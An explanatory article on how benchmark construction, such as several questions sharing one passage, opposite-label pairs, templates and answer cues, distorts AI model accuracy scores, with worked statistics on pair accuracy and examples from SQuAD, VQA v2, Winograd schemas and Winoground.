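# How the construction of a benchmark can distort model scores: paired items, shared context and answer cues

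## What does an accuracy figure assume about the test items?

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) models, made up of a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to track their progress and compare their models with competitors' models, and lawmakers have begun to write them into regulation. Most people read a benchmark score as the share of questions a model can answer using the ability being tested, and they assume that the questions are independent of one another. A benchmark's construction can make this reading false, even when every question is sensible and every answer in the key is correct.

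Each scored question in a benchmark is an *item*, and the answer the benchmark counts as correct is its *gold label*. An item may be a statement to mark as true or false, a passage with a question about it, or a bug in a program for the model to fix. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes evaluation as choosing which items to use, how to score each one and how to combine the scores. Evaluators usually use every item, give 1 for an answer that agrees with the gold label and 0 for any other, and take the mean. This mean is the *accuracy*, so 400 right answers out of 500 give an accuracy of 80%.

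Some of those right answers may be luck. A model that picks at random will be right on about 25% of items with four options, and on about half of true-or-false items. This accuracy is called the *chance level*. If a model can solve a share *k* of the items and guesses among *m* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. With four options, a model that can solve 60% of the items will score about 70%. The formula assumes blind guessing. If 70% of the gold labels are "true", a model that always answers "true" will score 70% without solving any items.

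### Where right answers come from, and where items come from

A score is evidence of an ability only if the right answers come from that ability. Psychologists, who test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, call this property *construct validity*. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Eriksson and colleagues cite a medical case in which it was missing. A model detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but most of the training images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model had learned to detect the drain, and when researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%.

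The other assumption is that the test items represent a larger set of questions of the same kind, since few people care about the particular items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating the questions as independent random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population", so that accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole. Under that assumption, an accuracy *a* on *n* items has a standard error, the typical distance between the sample figure and the true one, of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points to either side of the score.

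Real benchmarks are seldom built this way. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew at least some items at random from a defined set, and that 12.3% consisted entirely of readily available data. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

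An accuracy figure requires no assumption about where the test items came from if it describes only performance on those items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this *benchmark accuracy* and distinguishes it from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A claim about benchmark accuracy is much weaker than the one people usually want to make. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

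### Three ways a score can mislead

A reader wants to know *A*, the share of questions of some kind that a model can answer using the ability being tested. The observed score is *A* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is a fixed offset caused by how the test was built and *e* is the random error from sampling the questions.

If the bias *b* is not zero, the score is centred on the wrong value. For example, a model might be able to answer 60 of the 100 questions in a history quiz with written answers. If it receives the whole quiz at once, and the wording of other questions gives away the answers to ten of the remaining 40, it scores 70%. A quiz of 10,000 questions with the same flaw would also yield about 70%, because adding items reduces the random error *e* but does not change *b*.

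The error bar is wrong if *e* varies more, or less, than the reported standard error implies. Suppose a geography test consists of 50 true statements and their 50 negations, and a model answers "true" to everything. It gets exactly one item right in each pair, so it scores 50% on this test and on every other test of the same design. The formula gives a standard error of 5 points, but the real one is zero. Error bars can also be far too narrow, which is more dangerous because it makes small differences between models look real.

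In the worst case, the score does not depend on *A* at all, and the test measures something else. Suppose each item in a reading test has four options, and the correct option is the longest in 95 items out of 100. A model that always picks the longest option scores 95% without using the passage, so its score reflects skill at comparing lengths rather than reading. The difference between this case and an offset is one of degree, however. If a model relies on length only when it cannot work out the answer, the cue adds some points to a score that still measures reading.

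### Artefacts, bad answer keys and memorised tests

An *artefact* is a feature of a benchmark's construction that changes scores without reflecting the ability under test. One source is *shared context*, which is text, an image, a template or a compared object that appears in more than one item. A single mistake about it can affect all of those items. The structure of the labels can also distort scores, for example when one gold label is much more common than the others or when items come in pairs with opposite answers. *Leakage* is information about an item's answer that reaches the model by an unintended route, such as a closely related item in its training data. Answer cues are features of the item itself that can reveal the answer, such as the length of the correct option. Analysts look for them with partial-input baselines, which are models tested with a needed part of each item missing.

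Wrong gold labels and memorised tests are different, better-known faults. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, had both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Automatic tests of the program serve as the gold label in this benchmark, and experts found material faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so they rejected valid repairs that lacked it.

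The audited tasks were the hard ones, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole set. It still means that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If these were impossible to solve, no model could score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI tested its own model and models from Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. Bad grading was lowering scores while exposure to the answers was raising them, and readers could not detect either effect from the published percentage.

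Benchmark authors can fix these faults by correcting gold labels and keeping tests secret, but neither remedy removes artefacts. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data that model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A secret test with a perfect answer key may still contain a dozen questions about the same passage, or correct options that are longer than the rest. Memorisation is technically a form of leakage, but what leaks is the test item itself. The construction of a benchmark causes a different problem when a model has never seen the test item but has seen a related item whose answer reveals the correct one.

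### Ten questions about two passages

Consider a reading test of ten questions, five about each of two passages. A model correctly interprets 80% of such passages. It answers all five questions correctly when it interprets the passage correctly, and none when it doesn't. Its expected score is 80%, which matches the share of passages it interprets correctly. But each passage determines five answers, so the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. The table compares this test with one that asks the same model a single question about each of ten passages.

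| | Ten passages, one question each | Two passages, five questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 80% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 12.6 points | 28.3 points |
| Probability of full marks | 11% | 64% |
| Probability of 50% or less | 3% | 36% |

Full marks on the two-passage test are evidence of two successes, not ten. An analyst who saw a score of 50% and applied the usual formula to ten items would report a standard error of 15.8 points, little more than half the true standard deviation of 28.3 points. Adding questions about the same passages would not reduce that standard deviation, even with fifty questions on each. Adding two more passages would reduce it to 20 points.

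The example is extreme. A model will usually answer some questions correctly about a passage it has misread and miss some about a passage it has understood, so real tests fall between the two columns. Where a given test falls has to be estimated from its data. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly answers within each group are correlated. A reader who only wants to know the model's accuracy on these two passages doesn't need this correction, because the score is that accuracy.

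### Rankings, levels and who relies on them

General criticism of benchmarks covers more than how the items are built. Eriksson and colleagues sort it into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure and the gaming of results. In a 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but repairable. He partly defends them in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he writes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings do to a surprising degree. If that is right, adding ten points to every model's score does no harm to someone who only wants to know which model is better.

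The defence is weaker for language models than for image classifiers, which supplied most of the evidence for it. Hardt concedes that language models are trained on different amounts of test-like material, and that this threatens the rankings too. There is also direct evidence that a test's composition affects the rankings. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) reweighted items to reflect correlations among them, which moved models by as many as five places in a field of 14. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes ranked the models more alike than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing.

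Many users also need accurate score levels, not just the correct ranking of models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* contrasts the developer, who wants to know which changes improve a model, with the person who treats a score as a certificate. Developers now use scores in both ways. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, and SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of that progress. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to development, which they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the limits would be based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text, and on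 other measurements. Such a limit is set at a particular level, so an inflated or deflated measurement would trigger it at the wrong time.

Public authorities also rely on benchmarks. The EU AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe it, uses them in its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sound evaluation practice can inform decisions about which AI systems to buy and deploy. Some scores may not measure what they are meant to measure. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

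## Why do benchmarks contain items that share a context?

Benchmark authors let items share a context mostly to save work or to cancel a cue. A person who has read a passage can write five questions about it almost as easily as one. Cancelling a cue takes more effort because the author writes two nearly identical items with different gold labels, so that a model gains no advantage from using only what the items have in common.

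### Many questions about one passage

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write reading questions about Wikipedia paragraphs for *SQuAD*. The workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph and wrote up to five questions, highlighting each answer in the text. The questions about one paragraph on precipitation ask what makes it fall ("gravity"), which main form it takes besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail ("graupel"), and where droplets collide with ice crystals ("within a cloud"). Knowing one of these answers does not help with the others. The dataset has 107,785 questions but only 23,215 paragraphs, from 536 articles.

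The saving is larger when good questions are hard to write. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and accepted only those that an existing model failed to answer. They gave each worker five passages and paid $5 for at least 12 questions about any of them. The 96,567 questions cost about $60,000 including checks, or 62 cents each. In the test set, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, about 16 to a passage.

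*A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) reproduces a DROP passage about a census in which 22.5% of the people were German, 13.1% Irish and 9.8% Italian. The questions include which of the German and Irish groups is larger ("German"), which groups make up at least 10% ("German, Irish") and what percentage were not German (77.5). The labels are again unrelated, but a model that misreads the German figure could miss all three.

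### Templates and repeated comparisons

A template is a sentence with a gap that the author fills with different words. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used templates to test programs that detect hate speech. It filled the gap in "I hate [IDENTITY]" with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. All seven items have the same gold label, "hateful". The 460 templates produced 3,495 of the 3,901 cases.

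Templates save labour and give every group the same number of cases in the same words, so a difference in accuracy between groups cannot come from harder wording for one of them. Röttger and colleagues found such differences in two classifiers that used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. When annotators disagreed about 22 cases, the team kept the groups balanced by removing those cases and all others from the same templates, 173 in total.

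However, a classifier that reacts to the words "I hate" gets all seven items right, whoever the target is. HateCheck therefore also contains non-hateful contrasts, such as "I love immigrants". Including both kinds of item also exposes classifiers with the opposite failing. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, called almost everything harmless, so it was right on 96.2% of harmless statements of the type "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" but recognised only 7.9% of the hateful statements in the "I hate" category.

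Items can also share an object that the model has to compare with others. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ask models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and the gold label is the proposal with the higher score. Reusing proposals saves scoring effort, because 20 scored proposals yield 190 possible comparisons. The labels of comparisons that share a proposal are linked, though not always the same or always opposite, because a proposal with high scores tends to win every comparison it appears in. The final set has 92 comparisons, and no proposal appears in more than ten.

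### Small edits that change the answer

An *opposite-label pair* consists of two items that share a context, differ in one respect and have different gold labels. The best-known examples are Winograd schemas. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test, which judges whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In one schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big, and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase.

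The designers of the Winograd schemas added the second sentence because they worried that a programmer might find a trick, such as a bias in word order, that gave the answers without comprehension. The twin sentences have the same word order, so it cannot indicate which answer is right. The original plan was to show a contestant only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, but the 273-item test set that researchers adopted includes the twins, as *Back to Square One* (2021) describes. Separate schemas sometimes share material too. Many of the 114 schemas in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an early list, come in closely related pairs, and its compilers saw no serious drawback in this.

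Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the same idea to ten existing benchmarks. Experts slightly edited test items, typically in ways that changed the gold label. The edited items around one original form a *contrast set*. In the NLVR2 benchmark, for example, a model receives two photographs and a statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The statement is true, but changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false.

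These edits are meant to fill gaps that the original annotators left. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can use them to rule that answer out. A small edit changes the correct answer but leaves most such cues in place. For most of the benchmarks, an edit took one to three minutes. Models scored lower on the edited items in all ten benchmarks, by as much as 25.7 points on DROP. People scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the four that Gardner and colleagues checked. A good result on a contrast set proves less than a bad one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

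In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the verdict without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 original reviews, scored 80% on other originals but 51% on revised reviews. It had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones, among other things, and the workers had no reason to change those words.

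### Why pairing cancels a cue

When a film review and its revision have opposite sentiments, a rule that uses only the words they share has the same input for both. It therefore gives both the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Over *n* pairs, the rule gets *n* of the 2*n* items right, or exactly 50%.

A rule that uses only the shared words scores 50% on the full set of pairs, however well those words predicted the label before pairing. For example, a rule based on genre that is right for 80% of the original reviews is right for 20% of the revised ones. The classifier that Kaushik and colleagues tested scored 51% on the revised reviews rather than 20%, so it must also have used some of the words that the workers changed.

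The score of a rule that uses only the shared part of the items depends on the number of labels. If there are three labels and the shared part appears once with each, the rule scores one third. If the answers are open-ended, it gets at most one item of each pair right. The result is exact only when both items are in the test. A Winograd contestant who saw one sentence from each pair and used such a rule would score 50% on average, but could score higher by luck.

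### VQA v2: two photographs for every question

VQA was a popular dataset of questions about photographs. Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when they could see one. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that a model could therefore score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" by answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question or looking at the photograph. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is".

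Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset would not have solved the problem, because a model could still go by a question's opening words. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Goyal and colleagues concluded that the answer to each question had to vary. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already varied the answers to yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes, which people can easily rearrange to change the answer.

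Photographs are harder to rearrange, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing ones. They showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original, as measured by an image-recognition network. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became its gold label. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of a question and a photograph.

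A model that received only the question, trained on the old data, fell from 48.2% on the old test to 41.4% on the new one. The strongest model tested, which also received the photograph, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Training on the new data raised its score to 59.1%, partly because there was twice as much data. When the new training set was limited to the size of the old one, the model reached 56.1%.

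The cues may also have hidden differences between models. In the 2016 VQA competition, the four best entries were within 0.15 points of one another on yes-or-no questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the scores were so close because very different models were all exploiting the same regularities in the questions.

VQA v2 is only partly balanced. Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, such as one about the colour of a banana when all the bananas were yellow. For about 9% of questions, the second photograph had the same answer as the first. A model given only the questions still scored 67% on the yes-or-no items. On the fully paired clip-art scenes, guessing from the question is right about half the time, but never for both scenes of a pair, according to *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016).

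### BERT and the mirrored arguments

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) investigates why BERT scored so well on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model chooses between two *warrants*, statements that could connect the reason to a conclusion. One warrant supports the claim and the other supports its opposite. In the best of 20 training runs, BERT reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. This looked too high because the items require background knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as the fact that Google is a search engine.

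Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue to the correct answer. In 64% of the items it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the correct one 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone. The task is meaningless without the claim and reason, but BERT still scored 71% in its best run.

They explained the other six points by adding the gain from restoring only the reason (four points) to the gain from restoring only the claim (two points). This sum is weak evidence because it uses the best runs. In the median run, restoring the reason lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.4%. Mirroring the items was a more convincing test. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated, which made the other warrant correct. The table paraphrases one such pair.

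| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

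Both items have the same reason and the same two warrants, so a model that ignores the claim must get one right and one wrong. After training on the original items, BERT scored 53% on the mirrored test in its best run and about 50% in its median run. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

A model that used the claim but missed the negation would also score 50%. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, similarly suggests that simpler models failed to learn from opposing claims because the two claims are worded very similarly. Under either explanation, the model did not reach 77% by working out which warrant fitted the claim.

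### Cues that survive pairing

The 50% result applies only to rules that use the shared part alone. When Niven and Kao included negated claims in the training data, BERT scored above chance again, because certain words in the claim tended to appear with certain words in the correct warrant. The claim differs between the two items, so mirroring does not cancel a cue that involves it.

Levesque and colleagues had warned that word associations can give away the answer to a Winograd schema. In one of their bad examples, women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or, in the twin sentence, "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a model can match the changed word to the right noun and ignore the rest of the sentence. Such cues still got into the test. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that word associations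 affect 13.5% of the original items. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get it "removed" or "repaired". Sakaguchi and colleagues used an algorithm to filter such cues out of their own, larger set of schemas, but it sometimes deleted only one twin from a pair. About a third of the remaining questions had no twin, so pairing no longer protected them.

Kaushik and colleagues measured the difference between shared and edited text in SNLI, where a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must classify whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Their model scored 69.0% on the original items even though it was given only the hypothesis. Workers then edited some items to produce each of the other two labels, changing either the premise or the hypothesis.

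When the workers changed the premise, the model's score fell to 15.4%, as expected from the pairing argument. The hypothesis stays the same, so the model repeats its original answer. If that answer was right for the original item, as it was 69% of the time, it is wrong for both edited versions. If it was wrong, as it was the other 31% of the time, it is right for one of the two, which gives an expected score of 15.5% on the edited items. Averaged over the original item and its two edits, the model scores one third, as it would by guessing.

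When the workers changed the hypothesis instead, the model scored 53.2%, above the 34.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. The new hypotheses evidently contained some of the same cues as the old ones.

Editing can also leave detectable traces. BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77% of the time. A model could combine this distinction, which doesn't reveal the verdict by itself, with a cue in the shared words. It would follow the cue in reviews that look original and reverse it in those that look revised. If the cue is right for 80% of the originals, and its errors are independent of errors in detecting revisions, this strategy scores about 66% on a test where the cue alone would score 50%.

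## What does accuracy mean when items come in pairs?

A model that scores 75% on a test made of opposite-label pairs must be using more than the text the two items share, but the score does not show how. The model may answer both items correctly in half of the pairs and give the same answer to both items in the rest. Or it may give different answers to the two items in every pair, but get them the wrong way round in a quarter of the pairs. Analysts can tell these cases apart by counting the right answers in each pair.

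### From item accuracy to pair accuracy

*Item accuracy*, the measure discussed so far, is the share of items that a model gets right. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. Researchers also call it consistency, joint accuracy or, for sets of any size, a group score.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs and a model gets 150 of the 200 items right. The model gets both items right in 50 pairs if each of its 50 errors falls in a different pair, and in 75 pairs if the errors fall two to a pair. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both items right, is therefore between 50% and 75%.

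The same argument works for *n* pairs and any item accuracy *a*. The model makes 2*n*(1 − *a*) errors. If they come two to a pair, the model fails *n*(1 − *a*) pairs, so its pair accuracy is *a*. If each error falls in a different pair, the model fails twice as many pairs, so its pair accuracy is 1 − 2(1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1. This lower figure applies when *a* is at least 50%. Below that, there are more errors than pairs, and pair accuracy can be as low as zero.

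Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for pairs in which one item may be harder than the other. If a model gets a share *a*₁ of the first items right and *a*₂ of the second items, pair accuracy is at least *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a*₁ and *a*₂. Every value in between is possible, so item accuracy alone does not determine pair accuracy.

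If being right on one item has no bearing on being right on the other, the errors are independent and pair accuracy is *a*². The *within-pair error correlation*, φ (phi), measures the departure from independence. With pair accuracy written as *p*, and two items that are equally hard,

φ = (*p* − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*)).

φ is 1 if the model gets every pair either wholly right or wholly wrong, and 0 if errors are independent. It is negative if errors tend to fall in different pairs. Its lowest possible value is −(1 − *a*)/*a* when *a* is at least 50%, so it can reach −1 only at an item accuracy of exactly 50%.

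The room between the bounds shrinks as models improve:

| Item accuracy | Lowest pair accuracy | Pair accuracy if errors are independent | Highest pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 56.25% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 98% | 96% | 96.04% | 98% |

### Three models with the same score

Three hypothetical models each get 150 of 200 items right on a test made up of 100 pairs, each with one true item and one false item.

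| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both items right | 50 | 75 | about 56 |
| Pairs with one item right | 50 | 0 | about 38 |
| Pairs with neither item right | 0 | 25 | about 6 |
| Item accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pair accuracy | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| φ | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |

When a question has two possible answers and the items in a pair have opposite gold labels, a model that gets exactly one item right must have given the same answer to both, and a model that gets neither right must have swapped the two answers.

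Model A answers both items correctly in 50 pairs. In the other 50, it gives the same answer to both items, so it gets one right in each pair. In the Winograd schema about the trophy and the suitcase, for example, it might answer "the trophy" whether the problem is that something is too big or too small. Those 50 right answers bring its item accuracy to 75%, which overstates how often it can use the difference between two items. Its pair accuracy is 50%, the share of pairs in which it can use that difference.

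Model B gives different answers to the two items in all 100 pairs, but it has 25 pairs backwards. In such a pair, it would answer that the suitcase is too big and the trophy too small. A mistake about the shared context could cause this, such as misreading a figure in a passage that both answers depend on. Pair accuracy may also overstate Model B's ability. If the model saw both items together and used the fact that their answers must differ, it could solve 50 pairs, guess which answer goes with which item in the other 50, and get about 75 pairs right.

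Model C's errors on one item in a pair are unrelated to its errors on the other. It might solve half of all items, scattered at random over the pairs, and guess the rest. But a model that knew 56 pairs, gave the same answer to both items in 38, and reversed the answers in six would produce the same counts.

Someone classifying single, unrelated texts may not care which of the three models they use, since all three make the same number of errors. The difference between them matters if the task depends on noticing a small change, such as an added "not" in a contract. It also affects the score's precision, so the usual error bar is too wide for Model A and too narrow for Model B.

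### Pairs that should get the same answer

In a *same-label pair*, the two items differ in a way that should not affect the answer. If the model gets only one of them right, it changed its answer when it should not have.

Jiang and Zhai built such pairs from a puzzle about people standing in a line. The model reads comparisons between neighbours, in shuffled order, and must decide whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The second version rewords some comparisons, so "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them all again. They built 200 pairs at each of nine lengths, from four people to 1,024.

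With four people, GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 98.3% and got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 people, its mean accuracy was 73.1%, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and just one right in 32.7%.

A model can have nearly equal accuracy on two versions of the same puzzles even when many of its answers change between right and wrong. Over all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on the reworded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it went from right to wrong in 278 pairs and from wrong to right in 314, and it got both versions right in only 54.6% of pairs. Some of these changes may be random, because the models sampled their answers and could have given different ones to the same prompt. The low pair accuracy still shows that many right answers were unstable.

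A high φ is desirable on same-label pairs, but a model can get one without being able to do the task. If half of these pairs have the gold label "yes" and half "no", a model that always answers "yes" gets both items right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half, so φ is 1. On opposite-label pairs, the same model gets exactly one item right in every pair, so φ is −1. Pooling the two kinds of pair can therefore give a φ near zero for a model whose errors follow a fixed rule.

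### What a guesser would score

A model that guesses independently on a pair of two-option items gets both right 25% of the time. With *m* options per item, the chance level is 1/*m*². When the paired items have opposite labels, a rule that uses only their shared text gives both items the same answer, so its pair accuracy is zero.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) gives an example from a test of whether models keep track of which value is currently valid in a conversation. Qwen-7B-IT, a small language model, had an item accuracy of 43.4% but a pair accuracy of 2.7%, which means it got exactly one item right in 81% of pairs. If its errors had been independent, its pair accuracy would have been about 19%. Llama-70B-IT, a larger model, had a pair accuracy of 72.1% on the same test.

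The chance level is harder to work out when a group contains more than two judgements. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested whether models could match two captions to two photographs. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire". For each of 400 such groups, a model assigns a number to all four combinations of caption and photograph, and a higher number means a better match. Thrush and colleagues turned these numbers into three scores:

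- The *text score* counts a group if the model rates the right caption higher for each of the two photographs.
- The *image score* counts it if the model rates the right photograph higher for each of the two captions.
- The *group score* counts it only if all four of these comparisons come out right.

The text score and the image score each require two correct comparisons, so a model that assigned numbers at random would get 25% on both. It would get 16.67% on the group score, which requires all four comparisons to be correct. This is higher than the 6.25% expected from four independent comparisons because the comparisons reuse the same four numbers. They are all correct exactly when the two correct combinations have the two highest numbers, which is one of six equally likely outcomes. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) derives a general formula for the chance level with *k*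 photographs and *k* captions, (*k* − 1)!/(2*k* − 1)!, which gives one in 60 for groups of three.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| Random numbers | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.50% |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.25% | 20.50% | 14.25% |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00% | 14.00% | 10.50% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
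| VisualBERT | 15.50% | 2.50% | 1.50% |

Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested was below chance on the image score and the group score. A model can have a below-chance image score without doing worse than random guessing on single comparisons. If it picks the same photograph for both captions, it gets one of the two image comparisons right and receives no credit. VisualBERT's image score of 2.5% is compatible with getting up to 51.25% of the single comparisons right. Thrush and colleagues suspected that models were picking the same photograph in groups whose photographs came from the same series and looked alike, where most models had a group score of zero.

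Later models did much better. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a group score of 69.75%, still well below the human figure. They argue that the group score understates ability, and they prefer to compare the two complete ways of matching captions to photographs. This method relies on the known pairing and raises the chance level to 50%.

### The Winograd twins, scored together

Researchers had long scored the twin sentences of a Winograd schema separately. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both right, which lowered the chance level from 50% to 25%. They tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, after training it on WinoGrande, the larger set of schemas by Sakaguchi and colleagues.

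On 136 pairs from the original Winograd test, RoBERTa's item accuracy was 89.7% and its pair accuracy was 79.4%. Independent errors would have produced almost the same drop, to 80.5%. RoBERTa made 28 errors, each in a different pair, so it never got both items in a pair wrong, and its pair accuracy was the lowest possible for its item accuracy.

The drop was larger on 284 pairs from WinoGrande, from 71.5% of individual items to 58.5% of pairs. But pair accuracy was well above the 51.1% expected if errors on the twins were independent, and φ was about 0.36. RoBERTa got both twins wrong in 44 pairs. Its errors were more concentrated within pairs on WinoGrande than on the original test, although the larger drop alone would have suggested they were more scattered.

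Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had no training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the twins and asked the models which of the two words belonged there. For example, a model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "The trophy does not fit because the trophy is too ___."

All six models had a pair accuracy below 25% on WinoGrande, with the best, ALBERT-xxlarge, reaching 20.8%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models performed at chance level, and that training on large sets of schemas explained most of the apparent progress in common-sense reasoning.

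The conclusion about progress may be right, but "random" is not quite the right description. ALBERT-xxlarge's item accuracy of 58.7% and its pair accuracy together imply that it chose the same word for both twins in about 76% of pairs, whereas random guessing would do so in half. A preference for one of the two words, regardless of the rest of the sentence, would explain the result better than guessing. These figures describe models from 2018 to 2020 and don't show what current models can do.

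### Does pair accuracy add anything to item accuracy?

Pair accuracy usually rises with item accuracy, so a higher pair accuracy may only show that a model makes fewer errors. To account for this, *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes *relative consistency*, which compares a model's pair accuracy with what an equally accurate model would get if its right answers fell on items at random.

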